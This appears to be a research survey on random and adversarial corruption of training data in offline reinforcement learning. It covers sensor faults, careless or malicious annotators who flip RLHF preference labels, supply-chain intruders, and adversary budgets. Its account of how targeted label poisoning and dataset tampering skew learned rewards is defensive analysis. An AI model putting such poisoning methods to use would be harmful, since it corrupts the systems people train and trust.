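# Random and adversarial models of corrupted training data for learning agents

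## Offline learning and the records it learns from

Training data are corrupted when they differ from the truth, for example because a sensor drifts, a clerk mistypes, the logging code has a bug, or someone alters the file on purpose. A corruption model specifies which data may change, how often, how far and by what rule. Researchers use such models to test whether a learning method still works when part of its data is false, and to prove limits on how much worse it can get. In random corruption, the changes come from a fixed distribution, regardless of the harm they do. In adversarial corruption, someone, or an optimisation program acting for them, picks the changes to harm the learner or steer it to a goal. The learners considered here are agents in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take.

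### States, actions and values

The standard formalism is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s'|s,a)$ for each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, and the agent's task is to find a policy that maximizes the expected return.

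The value function $V(s)$ is the expected return of an agent that starts in $s$ and follows its policy. The action-value function $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in $s$ and then follows its policy. The Bellman equation links the two recursively, with $Q(s,a)$ equal to the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. A learner that does not know the transition probabilities uses the single recorded next state $s'$ and moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards the Bellman target $r + \gamma V(s')$.

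Suppose the reward is 3, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the current estimates of $V(s')$ and $Q(s,a)$ are 50 and 40. The target is 3 + 0.9 × 50 = 48, so training raises $Q(s,a)$. If the record instead contains a wrong next state with a value of 5, the target becomes 3 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.5 and training lowers $Q(s,a)$, even though the reward is unchanged. The error also spreads, because $V(s)$ depends on $Q(s,a)$ and is used in the target of every record that leads into $s$.

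### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner receives a static dataset of transitions and cannot collect more (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). Whatever produced the data, whether a person, an older program or a mixture, is called the behaviour policy. Medicine is one of the paper's examples of where this approach is useful, because treatment histories already exist and no clinician would let a half-trained policy treat patients. But a policy can improve on the behaviour policy only by acting differently, and the data contain little information about what would happen then. Levine and colleagues call this problem distributional shift. An agent that can act in the world corrects a wrong estimate by trying the action and observing the result, but an offline learner can check a false record only against the rest of the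 dataset.

Behaviour cloning is the simplest learner. It uses supervised learning to train a network to output the recorded action for the recorded state, without using rewards or next states. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) recommends it as a baseline in every offline problem. Its known weakness is drift, in which one mistake leads to unfamiliar states where more follow. Levine and colleagues analyse a clone that has learned from perfect actions and errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step on familiar states. Over $H$ steps, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes grows as $H^2\epsilon$, a term that equals 10 when $\epsilon$ = 0.001 and $H$ = 100. If the learner could gather correct actions in the states it actually reaches, the term would be $H\epsilon$, or 0.1.

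Pessimistic Q-learning deals with a fault in the ordinary kind, whose target is $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. The maximum runs over all actions, including those that no record contains, and for those $Q$ is guesswork. If three untried actions are each worth 10 and the guesses are 7, 10 and 16, the maximum is 16. The remedy of Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, is a penalty in the training loss,

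$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}[Q(s,a)]\right),$$

where $\mu$ favours the actions that currently look best. Minimising it lowers $Q$ on those actions and raises it on actions in the dataset. Kumar and colleagues prove that for a large enough $\alpha$ the learned value of a policy is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. The pessimism concerns actions missing from the data, though. The proof takes the records themselves to be genuine.

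Weighted imitation also copies dataset actions, but gives the good ones more weight. The best-known version is implicit Q-learning (IQL), from *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021). IQL never uses the value of an action outside the dataset. It fits $V(s)$ to the $Q$-values of recorded actions with an asymmetric squared error, weighted by $\tau$ when $Q$ exceeds $V$ and by $1-\tau$ when $Q$ is below $V$. With $\tau$ = 0.7 (the typical setting, according to *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026), which builds on IQL) and two equally common actions worth 0 and 10, $V$ settles at 7, which is closer to the better action's value than the average, 5, is. IQL fits $Q$ to the target $r + \gamma V(s')$ by ordinary squared error, and then trains the policy to copy each recorded action with weight $\exp(\beta(Q-V))$. For $\beta$ = 0.1, the good action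 in the example has weight 1.35 and the bad one 0.50.

Sequence models do not use a Bellman target. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) trains a network of the type used for language to predict the actions in a trajectory, which is written as a return-to-go, state and action for each step. The return-to-go is the sum of rewards from the present step to the end. At test time the user enters a high desired return, and the network produces actions that went with such returns in the data. For rewards of 3, 2 and 4, the returns-to-go are 9, 6 and 4. If someone changes the last reward to −20, they become −15, −18 and −20, so one false reward also changes the return-to-go of every earlier step in the trajectory. Newer designs such as *Decision Titan* (2026) keep the basic scheme and extend its memory.

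### The D4RL datasets and the normalised score

Experiments need data that everyone can get and an environment in which to try the result. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, supplied both: a collection of datasets, each paired with a simulator. The part that matters most for corruption research covers three simulated robots that have to move forward, named Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. For each robot there are several datasets:

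- "random" comes from an untrained policy;
- "medium" holds a million steps from a policy whose training Fu and colleagues stopped early (Chen and colleagues put it at about a third of expert performance);
- "medium-replay" is the log of everything the agent did on its way to that level, mistakes included;
- "medium-expert" mixes medium and expert data in equal parts.

The replay logs are much smaller than the rest. In the 2020 release, the Hopper log has 200,920 steps, and the logs for the other two robots have about 101,000 each.

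Raw returns differ from robot to robot, so Fu and colleagues rescale them:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{random score}}{\text{expert score} - \text{random score}}.$$

A score of 0 is the average return of an agent that acts uniformly at random, and 100 is that of an expert, which for these robots is an agent trained online with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm. If random play earned 20 and the expert 3,220, a policy that earned 1,620 would score 50. Scores can fall below 0 or exceed 100. Chen and colleagues report 107.6 for Decision Transformer on Hopper's medium-expert data. Across nine of these datasets, all clean, they report average scores of 74.7 for Decision Transformer, 63.9 for conservative Q-learning and 46.4 for behaviour cloning. The scale is still in use, for example in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*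 (2026).

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Diverse Data Corruption*, corrupt the medium-replay sets and test the trained policies in the uncorrupted simulator. They chose medium-replay as the more realistic data because it comes from an agent in the middle of training, which is a fairly weak sense of "realistic". Fu and colleagues included the three robots for consistency with earlier work, and warned that benchmarks built on data from trained policies "can give a misleading sense of progress".

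### One record and four ways to falsify it

A record, or transition, is one stored step $(s, a, r, s')$, consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The Farama Foundation's documentation for *Hopper*, a task in its Gymnasium library of simulated tasks, gives an example. The robot is a single leg with a torso, thigh, lower leg and foot. The state is 11 numbers: the height and angle of the torso, three joint angles and six velocities. The action is three torques between −1 and 1. The reward is 1 for staying upright, plus the forward speed, minus 0.001 times the sum of the squared torques. Each step lasts 0.008 seconds.

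In this example, a hopper starts a step with its torso at a height of 1.25 m and leaning by 0.02 radians. It applies torques of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.1, moves 1.6 cm forward (2 m per second) and ends the step at a height of 1.26 m. The reward is 1 + 2 − 0.00035, or 3.00 after rounding. The numbers are invented, but the reward formula is real. Each row below changes one part and keeps the other three unchanged.

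| Part changed | True entry | False entry | False statement about the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| State $s$ | lean of 0.02 | lean of 0.15 | A hopper tipping over received these torques and hopped on happily |
| Action $a$ | foot torque of 0.1 | foot torque of 0.9 | A hard push with the foot produced this hop, and the behaviour policy pushes hard in this state |
| Reward $r$ | 3.00 | −20 | This ordinary hop was a disaster |
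| Next state $s'$ | height of 1.26 m | height of 0.60 m | These torques made a standing hopper collapse (below 0.7 m it counts as fallen) |

The last row is an example of dynamics corruption, a change that misstates what an action leads to. Some of these false values are easier to detect than others. A reward of −20 would require the robot to move backwards at about 20 m per second, and a fall of 65 cm within one step would require a speed of 81 m per second. The false torque is harder to detect because, under the formula, it would lower the reward by only 0.0008.

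The effect of corrupted data depends on which parts of each record the learner uses. Behaviour cloning uses only the state $s$ and the action $a$, so corrupting the reward or the next state does not affect it. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, its scores under these two kinds of corruption are identical. Conservative Q-learning and IQL use all four parts. Decision Transformer uses states, actions and rewards, and has no separate entry for the next state.

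The number of parts of a record that can be corrupted independently depends partly on how the data is stored. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses whole trajectories, in which the next state of one step is the state of the following step, so it counts three independent parts instead of four. Changing one stored state therefore falsifies two records. In a file of separate records, someone can change $s'$ without changing the following record's $s$, but if the file preserves the order of the steps, comparing the two entries will reveal the mismatch. An experimenter who corrupts next states has to decide which kind of file the supposed attacker had access to.

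### When the falsehood enters, and whether anyone meant it

Training-time corruption alters the dataset, but the trained policy then acts in a clean environment on true observations. In a test-time attack, the learner trains on true data and an attacker perturbs its observations once it is acting. Yang and colleagues note that many earlier papers on robust offline reinforcement learning concern test-time attacks, so readers can't tell from the word "robust" in a title which kind of corruption a paper studies. Xu and colleagues also test the two together, training on corrupted data and then perturbing the trained policy's observations.

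Training data can be corrupted by unintended errors or by deliberate poisoning. Unintended errors are easy to document, even in benchmarks. The version history of the Farama Foundation's Hopper environment records a bug, fixed in version 5, that gave the reward for staying upright on every step, even when the agent had fallen. Since an episode ends by default at the first step where the agent has fallen, the bug added one point per fall. *Value Memory Graph* (2022) mentions that earlier versions of some D4RL datasets marked the wrong steps as the ends of episodes. Neither bug was an attack, but the Hopper bug doesn't resemble random noise either, because it always affected the same kind of step and always raised the reward. A corruption model that includes only independent noise and adversaries leaves out errors of this kind.

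### Learning from human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, starts from a different sort of record. People judge which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and each judgement is a preference label. A second network, the reward model, learns from many labels to score the preferred answer above the rejected one. In the last stage, the language model is the policy, the prompt and the text so far are the state, the next piece of text is the action, and the reward model's score is the reward. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore treats RLHF as a branch of the same subject as robot control. The simplest corruption here is a label flip, which reverses the judgement, leaves both answers unchanged, and affects the policy only through the reward model. Yang and colleagues cite this setting in their introduction,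 writing that annotators may "inadvertently or deliberately" give wrong responses or assign higher rewards to harmful ones. Their main experiments, however, corrupt the four-part records of simulated robots and involve no annotators.

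## Naming a source of corruption and showing it is plausible

An annotator who judges chatbot answers has no way to change the height of a hopper's torso in a log file. Yang and colleagues nevertheless mention such annotators to explain why they corrupt robot data, and some later papers do much the same. Anyone who specifies a corruption model should first name the person or thing that spoils the data. Then it is possible to check whether this source can reach the part of the record that the model changes, and whether its errors would look like the ones the model generates. Researchers mostly name four sources:

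| Source | What it can change | Pattern of error to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Failing sensor | States and next states, and rewards if software computes them from the sensor | One coordinate wrong over a long run of records, often in the same direction |
| Careless annotator | Preference labels or scores, and answers where the job includes writing them | Errors on close or confusing items, clustered by person and by session |
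| Malicious annotator | The same as a careless one | Errors on a chosen topic, all in one direction, with correct labels elsewhere |
| Intruder in the data supply chain | Every file that the intruder can write to, and possibly the labelling instructions | Whatever serves the aim, perhaps made to look normal |

### Failing sensors

A robot's sensors are a likely source of corrupted data. A biased sensor is off by a constant amount, while a drifting sensor has an error that grows over time. During a dropout, readings go missing, and the software may fill the gap with the last value it received. The table shows what a faulty height sensor would log if a hopper rose by 1 cm per step. The numbers are invented, and real drift is usually much slower.

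| Fault | Recorded heights (m) | What the records state |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25, 1.26, 1.27, 1.28 | The hopper rises by 1 cm per step |
| Bias of 10 cm | 1.35, 1.36, 1.37, 1.38 | The rise per step is right, the height is wrong |
| Drift of 1 cm per step | 1.25, 1.27, 1.29, 1.31 | The hopper rises twice as fast as it really does |
| Dropout of two readings | 1.25, 1.25, 1.25, 1.28 | Two actions had no effect, and the next lifted the hopper by 3 cm |
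| One stray reading | 1.25, 1.36, 1.27, 1.28 | The hopper jumped 11 cm and then fell 9 cm |

The single stray reading produces two false steps because it appears in two records, as it would in the trajectory files of Xu and colleagues. Yang and colleagues corrupt $s$ and $s'$ independently, so one record might end at 1.36 m while the next starts at the true 1.26 m. A sensor that took only one reading at that moment could not cause this mismatch.

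The usual noise also differs from a sensor fault in its extent. Xu and colleagues disturb 30% of the records, adding fresh random noise to every coordinate of a disturbed state. A broken height sensor corrupts only one of the hopper's 11 numbers, but it does so in every record from the moment it breaks. A learner that averages over many records can remove much of the random noise, but none of a constant bias. The fault may also affect the reward. If the reward is computed from measured speed, a speed sensor that reads 0.5 m per second too high adds 0.5 to every reward under the Hopper formula.

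Timing also matters, because a sensor fails while the robot is acting. If the controller relies on the faulty sensor, it chooses its action for the false state, and the data correctly record how it responds to that reading. Experimenters add noise to a finished dataset, in which each action still fits the true state, so a learner that copies actions trains on pairs of readings and actions that never occurred. The crash of Lion Air Flight 610 in 2018 involved a controller that relied on a biased sensor. Investigators found that one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, read about 21 degrees too high. The flight-control software acted on the false value and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

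Papers on corrupted offline data rarely go into this much detail. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the Yang and colleagues of 2023, introduce a learning method called TRACER in *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions*. They give "random noise from sensor failures" as a real-world example and cite three earlier papers on robust offline learning in support, including the 2023 paper. Neither the example nor the citations show how often sensors fail or what the failures look like. Maintenance logs or a comparison of two sensors that measure the same quantity would provide that evidence. Until someone supplies such data for the robot in question, independent noise on every coordinate is a convenient test but a poor model of a broken sensor.

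### Careless annotators

The evidence about human error is much better. In the usual RLHF task, an annotator can change only the preference label. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) cites four earlier papers for its claim that noise in real preference data often exceeds 20%. An experimenter shouldn't use such a figure directly as the corruption rate $c$. If it comes from disagreement between two annotators who each err independently on a fraction $e$ of the items, they disagree on $2e(1-e)$ of them, so 20% disagreement means that each is wrong about 11% of the time. People can also disagree without anyone being wrong when the choice between two answers is a matter of taste.

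In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) looked for wrong labels in two human-labelled datasets. Their method, which treats a small share of the labels as outliers, flagged 1.2% of the labels in Anthropic's collection of dialogues and 10.8% in a collection of summaries of Reddit posts. The choices of the language model Claude 3 matched the flagged labels less often than the others, which suggests that many of the flagged labels were mistakes. But the method flags any label to which its own trained model assigns a low enough probability, and the researchers tune the cut-off. The percentages are therefore shares of suspicious labels, and the true error rates could be higher or lower.

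*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of its 2022 data collection. The company did not filter workers by how well they agreed with others, but it banned a small number "who were providing very poor quality data". That description fits laziness or confusion at least as well as hostility.

In *Position*, the most detailed study of annotators' behaviour, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) ask whether the answers people give in RLHF are preferences at all. They searched two datasets with scores of up to 100, PRISM and PluriHarms, for cases where the same person had scored nearly the same material twice. They counted a gap of 15 points or more as an inconsistency, and found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent. One annotator scored an exchange of "Hello" and a standard chatbot greeting three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Another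 scored two descriptions of how to sabotage a nuclear reactor, which differed only in wording, at 100 and 0 for harmfulness.

In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistencies concerned exactly the same exchange with the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of these to annotators who had no real opinion and gave a number because the task required one, 14 to judgements formed on the spot from whatever came to mind, 4 to confusion about the task, and 1 to a genuine view that had not yet settled. A different taxonomy might sort the cases differently, but sabotage seems an unlikely explanation for a greeting that was scored 10 one day and 100 another.

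These errors also tend to go in one direction. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of the prompts. The body of the paper reports the 13 points as the gap between the two halves, although the abstract presents it as the effect of removing annotators. If the halves are equal in size, dropping one would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. Part of the gap might come from the rating scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

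Even with these reservations, the result matters for modelling annotators. The inconsistent people erred towards leniency, as a saboteur would, so labels that lean towards harmful content do not prove malice. An employer could not easily have screened these people out, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, and it persisted among those who passed attention checks. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the problem is "not reducible to 'bad annotators'". Setting $c$ to 0.186 on the basis of this study would still be a mistake, because these people rated single prompts and did not compare answers, so 18.6% is not a rate of label flips.

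One annotator's errors may also come in runs. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether a rater's state changes during the work and distorts the labels given in that state, and it proposes a way to audit for this. This is still a hypothesis. If it is right, a model that flips each label independently with the same probability leaves out something important, because many mistakes made in the same state do not cancel out the way scattered ones do.

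### Malicious annotators

Some annotators fake their work to get paid for little effort, not to attack the model. Futurism, relaying a 2025 report in Inc. magazine, describes "spammers" at Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, who took money for bogus work on the company's projects for Google. A spammer who picks between two answers without reading them will be right half the time. If spammers supply 10% of the labels, about 5% of all labels will be false, spread over every topic and traceable to a limited number of accounts. For modelling purposes, this corruption is random, even though the spammers act in bad faith.

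A saboteur with a goal would leave a different pattern of errors. Suppose 2% of a dataset's comparisons concern a certain ethnic group, and a few annotators with an agenda reverse half of these and label everything else correctly. The corruption rate is then 1% over the whole dataset but 50% on that topic. An employer who mixes in golden questions, which are test items with known answers, would catch the spammer quickly but miss the saboteurs unless some of the test items fell within the chosen topic. An experiment that spreads errors evenly over the dataset is a poor test of this threat at any corruption rate $c$.

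People have deliberately mislabelled data where the public supplies the labels. Elie Bursztein, a security researcher at Google, reported in 2018 that groups of spammers had tried to mislead Gmail's spam filter by marking huge amounts of spam as "not spam", with at least four large attempts within a few months. The spammers had an obvious motive and needed only email accounts. A contractor paid to compare chatbot answers must first be hired, risks losing the income, and usually gains nothing if the model gets worse. The Gmail case is therefore a good precedent for feedback buttons in a public chatbot, but a weaker one for paid annotation.

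Bukharin and colleagues warn that paid evaluators may maliciously assign wrong preference labels, which they call an "even more concerning scenario". They imagine a company training a system to moderate social media, with annotators who mark hate speech or misinformation as desirable. The motive is believable, and the annotators would control the labels they falsify. But one of the causes they list for *intentional* mislabelling is a "lack of understanding" of the system's goals, which would cause honest mistakes. For evidence they cite two works on crowdsourcing from 2013 and 2014, which predate the use of RLHF on language models and so can't document malicious labelling there. The paper's experiments simulate several kinds of human error and random label flips, but no malicious annotators.

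### The annotator example in papers about robots

Yang and colleagues give the standard justification, that RLHF annotators may give incorrect responses or "assign higher rewards for harmful responses", but cite no source for it. A year later, Yang, Wang and colleagues shorten it to "adversarial attacks during RLHF data collection" and cite the same earlier robustness papers that they cite for sensor failures. Xu and colleagues, whose paper shares several authors with the 2023 paper, do not mention annotators and call noise from data collection or malicious attacks "inevitable".

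He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, adapt the example to robots. They study agents that train on a fixed dataset and then continue to learn by acting. In their example, annotators help collect data for vision-language-action models, which control robots from images and written instructions, and may "deliberately introduce incorrect trajectories into the dataset". He and colleagues later call such scenarios common, citing works that include Yang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues. This chain of citations ends at a sentence that has no source. None of these papers, nor that of Bukharin and colleagues, cites a documented case in which a paid annotator deliberately mislabelled RLHF data to make a model harmful. The lack of a cited case is only weak evidence that it never happens, since data suppliers have little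 reason to publicise such cases and a careful saboteur is hard to tell from a person with unusual opinions.

Even if malicious annotators were common, the example would not fit most of the experiments. Annotators in RLHF usually compare answers rather than assign rewards. A false label shifts the reward model slightly, and the reward model then scores every answer in training, so if 5% of the labels are false, all of the rewards might change a little. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, replace the rewards in 30% of the records and leave the other 70% exact.

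There are exceptions. Ghafouri and colleagues note that some projects, such as PRISM, ask annotators to rate a single answer, and a rating is much closer to a reward. Even there, the scale limits the damage, because an annotator can't enter a million on a scale that ends at 100. The other half of the sentence, about "incorrect responses", also makes sense if it refers to people who write answers for the model to imitate. In the four-part record, a bad answer of this kind is a bad action.

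Annotators are not a plausible source of corrupted states and next states. In a language model, the next state is the text so far plus the newly added text. Nobody measures it, and anyone who has the old text and the addition can check it. In a robot, the next state depends on physics, and an annotator who watches a recording has no influence on the numbers in the log. The demonstrators whom He and colleagues have in mind do influence the states, but not in the way the experiments simulate. If someone steering a robot arm deliberately knocks over a glass, the dataset now contains a bad action, but the states before and after it are true because the glass really did fall. He and colleagues, however, also add noise to stored next states. They specify that the agent's interaction with its environment stays clean and that the corruption happens during storage in the buffer, the memory from which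 the agent learns, and annotators play no part in that storage.

This gap between the example and the experiments matters more because the four kinds of corruption do different amounts of damage. In the adversarial experiments of Yang and colleagues, the attack closest to "higher rewards for harmful responses" reverses the sign of the reward in 30% of the records, and IQL still reaches an average normalised score of 57.8 over the three robots. When the attack changes next states instead, the average drops to 9.3. The example therefore comes closest to justifying an attack that IQL withstands fairly well, and gives no reason to expect the much more damaging attack on next states.

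The example justifies research on false preference labels, including labels that someone falsifies to achieve a goal. On a generous reading, it also covers rewards when people score a robot's behaviour directly, and actions when people demonstrate the task. It does not justify changes to measured states or next states, and it gives no reason to choose a corruption rate of 30% over 3%. The robot experiments still measure how false data affects learners, whatever the source. A paper can present them as stress tests, but to call them realistic it must name a source of corruption that could write to the data file.

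### Intruders in the data supply chain

Someone with write access to a stored dataset can change any part of any record, as the experiments on robots assume. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) explicitly assumes an attacker who has full access to the dataset and may alter up to a fraction $c$ of the samples, each of which consists of two recorded behaviours and a preference between them. An annotator could reverse the preference, but only an intruder, or an insider with the same access, could also rewrite the behaviours. A bug in the storage software can also change any part of any record by accident. For example, shifting the column of actions by one step falsifies nearly every record.

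The best-known recent incident concerns Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor had confirmed a security breach. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the attack came through LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. Hackers used stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions of the library, which were online for about 40 minutes on March 27, 2026 and collected passwords and access keys, including those for cloud storage and databases. The extortion group Lapsus$ later claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data.

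Neither article reports that the hackers changed any data, which is what matters for a corruption model. Nolan mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach may have compromised datasets of Mercor's customers, but the article otherwise describes theft and the publication of samples. The Next Web adds that Lapsus$ was auctioning the data. A stolen database key may allow its holder to write as well as read, so the hackers could perhaps have inserted false labels. But doing so would have earned them nothing, because extortionists make money by announcing what they have taken, and poisoning a dataset requires the victim to keep trusting it. The Mercor incident is therefore not an example of poisoning, though a state or a competitor might have the patience for it.

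Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale AI kept documents about its projects for major clients in Google Docs files that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. It reported no sign of tampering. The case points to a way to corrupt data that the usual corruption models leave out. An outsider who edits the labelling instructions doesn't have to touch the dataset, because honest annotators who follow the altered instructions will produce the false labels. Their errors would be consistent from person to person, so checking for agreement between annotators would not reveal them.

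Both incidents make it more believable that an attacker knows a lot about the data. The Next Web lists data selection criteria, labelling protocols and training strategies among the things the Mercor breach may have exposed. Someone who has these knows which answers the annotators are supposed to prefer and perhaps how the company checks their work. That supports a model in which the adversary can read the dataset before choosing what to change. How much the adversary can change is a separate assumption, and neither incident can be used to estimate it.

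## Setting what the adversary knows and how much may change

An adversary that has read the whole dataset can do more harm with a thousand false records than one that writes them without seeing the data. A corruption model therefore has to state when the adversary acts, what it knows, and how much it may change (its budget). These choices determine how much harm even a well-designed learner might have to accept.

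### Acting during or after collection

In the simplest case, the adversary corrupts a finished dataset. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, assume that an experimenter first collects $N$ true records. The adversary inspects them all and replaces up to $cN$ of them with anything it likes, and the learner receives the result without being told which records are false. This fits an intruder who edits stored files, where changing one record does not affect the others.

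In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023) let the adversary act while the data is being collected. After the data collector chooses an action, the adversary changes the reward and the next state before the collector sees them, and the episode continues from the changed state. If the adversary tips a hopper robot slightly at step 400 of a 1,000-step episode, the 600 later records differ from those of an undisturbed episode, but each still correctly shows how a hopper moves from its current position. Counting every record that differs gives a corruption rate of about 60%, while counting only records that show the dynamics incorrectly gives 0.1%. Ye and colleagues count only departures from the true rewards and dynamics, because it is hard to tell whether a later difference comes from the current step or an earlier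 one.

Their experiments use a different adversary, which falsifies rewards and next states in saved D4RL datasets but leaves the later steps unchanged. Leaving those steps unchanged hardly matters for false rewards if the behaviour policy does not react to rewards, but it matters a great deal for false next states, such as when a controller relies on a faulty sensor.

The team that studied finished datasets also defined an online version, in which the learner gathers its own data. In *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the adversary sees the state, action, true reward and true next state at each step, then decides whether to replace the reward and next state. It may interfere in at most a fraction $c$ of the episodes, but it can change every step within those. One of the paper's examples is a hostile chatbot user, who controls both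 the feedback and the next turn of the conversation. Because the user did type that turn, the corrupted next state is real and misleads the learner only about how people usually reply.

A corruption rate also needs a unit, such as episodes or records. In a dataset of 1,000 episodes with 1,000 records each, an adversary who may change 1% of the episodes can change 10,000 records, all within 10 episodes. An adversary who may change 1% of the records can also change 10,000, but can spread them over all 1,000 episodes, ten to each.

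### Knowing the data and the learner

An oblivious adversary chooses its changes before seeing the data, while an adaptive one chooses them afterwards. Suppose half of the rewards in a dataset are 1, half are 0, and the adversary may set 1% of them to 0. About half of the records an oblivious adversary picks at random are already 0, so the average reward falls from 0.5 to about 0.495. An adaptive adversary can pick only 1s, which lowers the average to 0.49.

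That is a modest gain, but in online learning the order of moves can matter more. Zhang and colleagues explain in the online paper that in most earlier work on adversarial rewards, the adversary had to fix the rewards for an episode before the episode began. A learner could then protect itself by choosing actions at random, because the adversary did not know which action's reward to corrupt. Randomising protects the learner much less against an adversary who sees the action first.

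Theoretical results usually assume, without stating it, that the adversary knows the learning algorithm. A worst-case bound covers the task and corruption that most hurt a given algorithm, which is equivalent to facing an adversary who knows that algorithm. Zhang and colleagues make this assumption explicit in their definition for online learning. A real attacker may have only a rough idea of how the data's owner will use it. Experiments often assume a level of knowledge somewhere in between. In Ye and colleagues' attacks on next states, for example, the attacker knows the data and the general type of learner but not the victim's trained network, so it trains its own networks on the clean data and uses them to find harmful changes.

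### Three ways to limit the damage

The oldest budget comes from the statistician Peter Huber, who introduced it in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964). In Huber's mixture, the data come from the distribution

$$(1-c)P + cQ,$$

where $P$ is the true distribution and $Q$ can be any other. For each record, chance decides whether it comes from $P$ or $Q$. With 1,000 records and $c$ = 1%, about 10 are false, give or take 3. The adversary chooses $Q$, but has no say in which true records go missing. This is a reasonable model of bad annotators who receive a random share of the work.

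Under c-contamination, the adversary also chooses which records to corrupt. Zhang and colleagues say in the offline paper that this kind of setting is called "Huber's contamination model" in robust statistics, but c-contamination allows a stronger adversary than Huber's mixture does. Suppose that one state-action pair has 2,000 of the 100,000 records in a dataset and that its true reward is always 0. The adversary wants the pair to look highly rewarded, with $c$ = 1% and rewards of at most 1. Under c-contamination, it can change 1,000 of the pair's 2,000 rewards to 1, which raises the average to 0.5. Under Huber's mixture, it can put all its false records on this pair, but about 1,980 true ones remain, so the average reaches only 0.34.

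Cumulative corruption adds up the sizes of the changes instead of counting them. Ye and colleagues trace it to work by Lykouris and colleagues (2018) on bandits, which are learning problems with actions and rewards but no changing state. If the adversary shifts the reward in round $t$ by $\zeta_t$, the cumulative corruption is $\zeta = \sum_t |\zeta_t|$. To include false next states, Ye and colleagues measure how far the corruption moves the expected Bellman target (the reward plus the value of the next state) for value functions between 0 and 1, then add these shifts over all records.

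In a dataset of 1,000 rewards, the two ways of keeping count can disagree completely:

| Corruption | Rate $c$ | Cumulative corruption $\zeta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 rewards wrong by 1 | 1% | 10 |
| All 1,000 rewards wrong by 0.01 | 100% | 10 |
| One reward wrong by 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000,000 |

A sensor with a small constant bias is similar to the case in the middle row. It falsifies every record, so a guarantee for c-contamination is useless, but the total change may still be small. An intruder who can type any number into a few fields is similar to the case in the last row, where a limit on the number of changed records is more natural.

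### Equal totals from different corruptions

Nobody can easily compute $\zeta$ for a simulated robot, since this would require the exact probabilities of next states. Ye and colleagues therefore approximate it in their experiments by

$$\zeta \approx N \times c \times m,$$

where $m$ is the corruption scale. In one experiment they add random noise to the next states of HalfCheetah, using about a million records, a rate of 20% and a scale of 2.0. The formula gives 400,000. A rate of 40% at a scale of 1.0 would also give 400,000, and so would 0.4% at a scale of 100.

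These datasets are very different. In the first, 200,000 next states are wrong by up to two standard deviations per coordinate, and a learner that discounts outliers may be able to ignore many of them. In the second, 400,000 are wrong by up to one standard deviation, which is harder to tell from ordinary variation. The totals are equal only because the formula is an approximation. Under the definition, a false next state can move the expected target by at most 1, because the values lie between 0 and 1. The 200,000 false records can therefore contribute at most 200,000, half of what the formula gives, while the 400,000 could in principle contribute 400,000.

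The formula also ignores how the changes are distributed. Random noise drawn uniformly between $-m$ and $m$ has an average size of $m/2$, while an adversary may change every coordinate by the full $m$. The mismatch can be larger for rewards. Ye and colleagues warn that the approximation may not hold for them, but use it for simplicity. Their adversarial attack multiplies a reward by $-m$, so with $m = 3$ a true reward of 3 becomes −9, an error of 12 that is counted as 3 in the formula.

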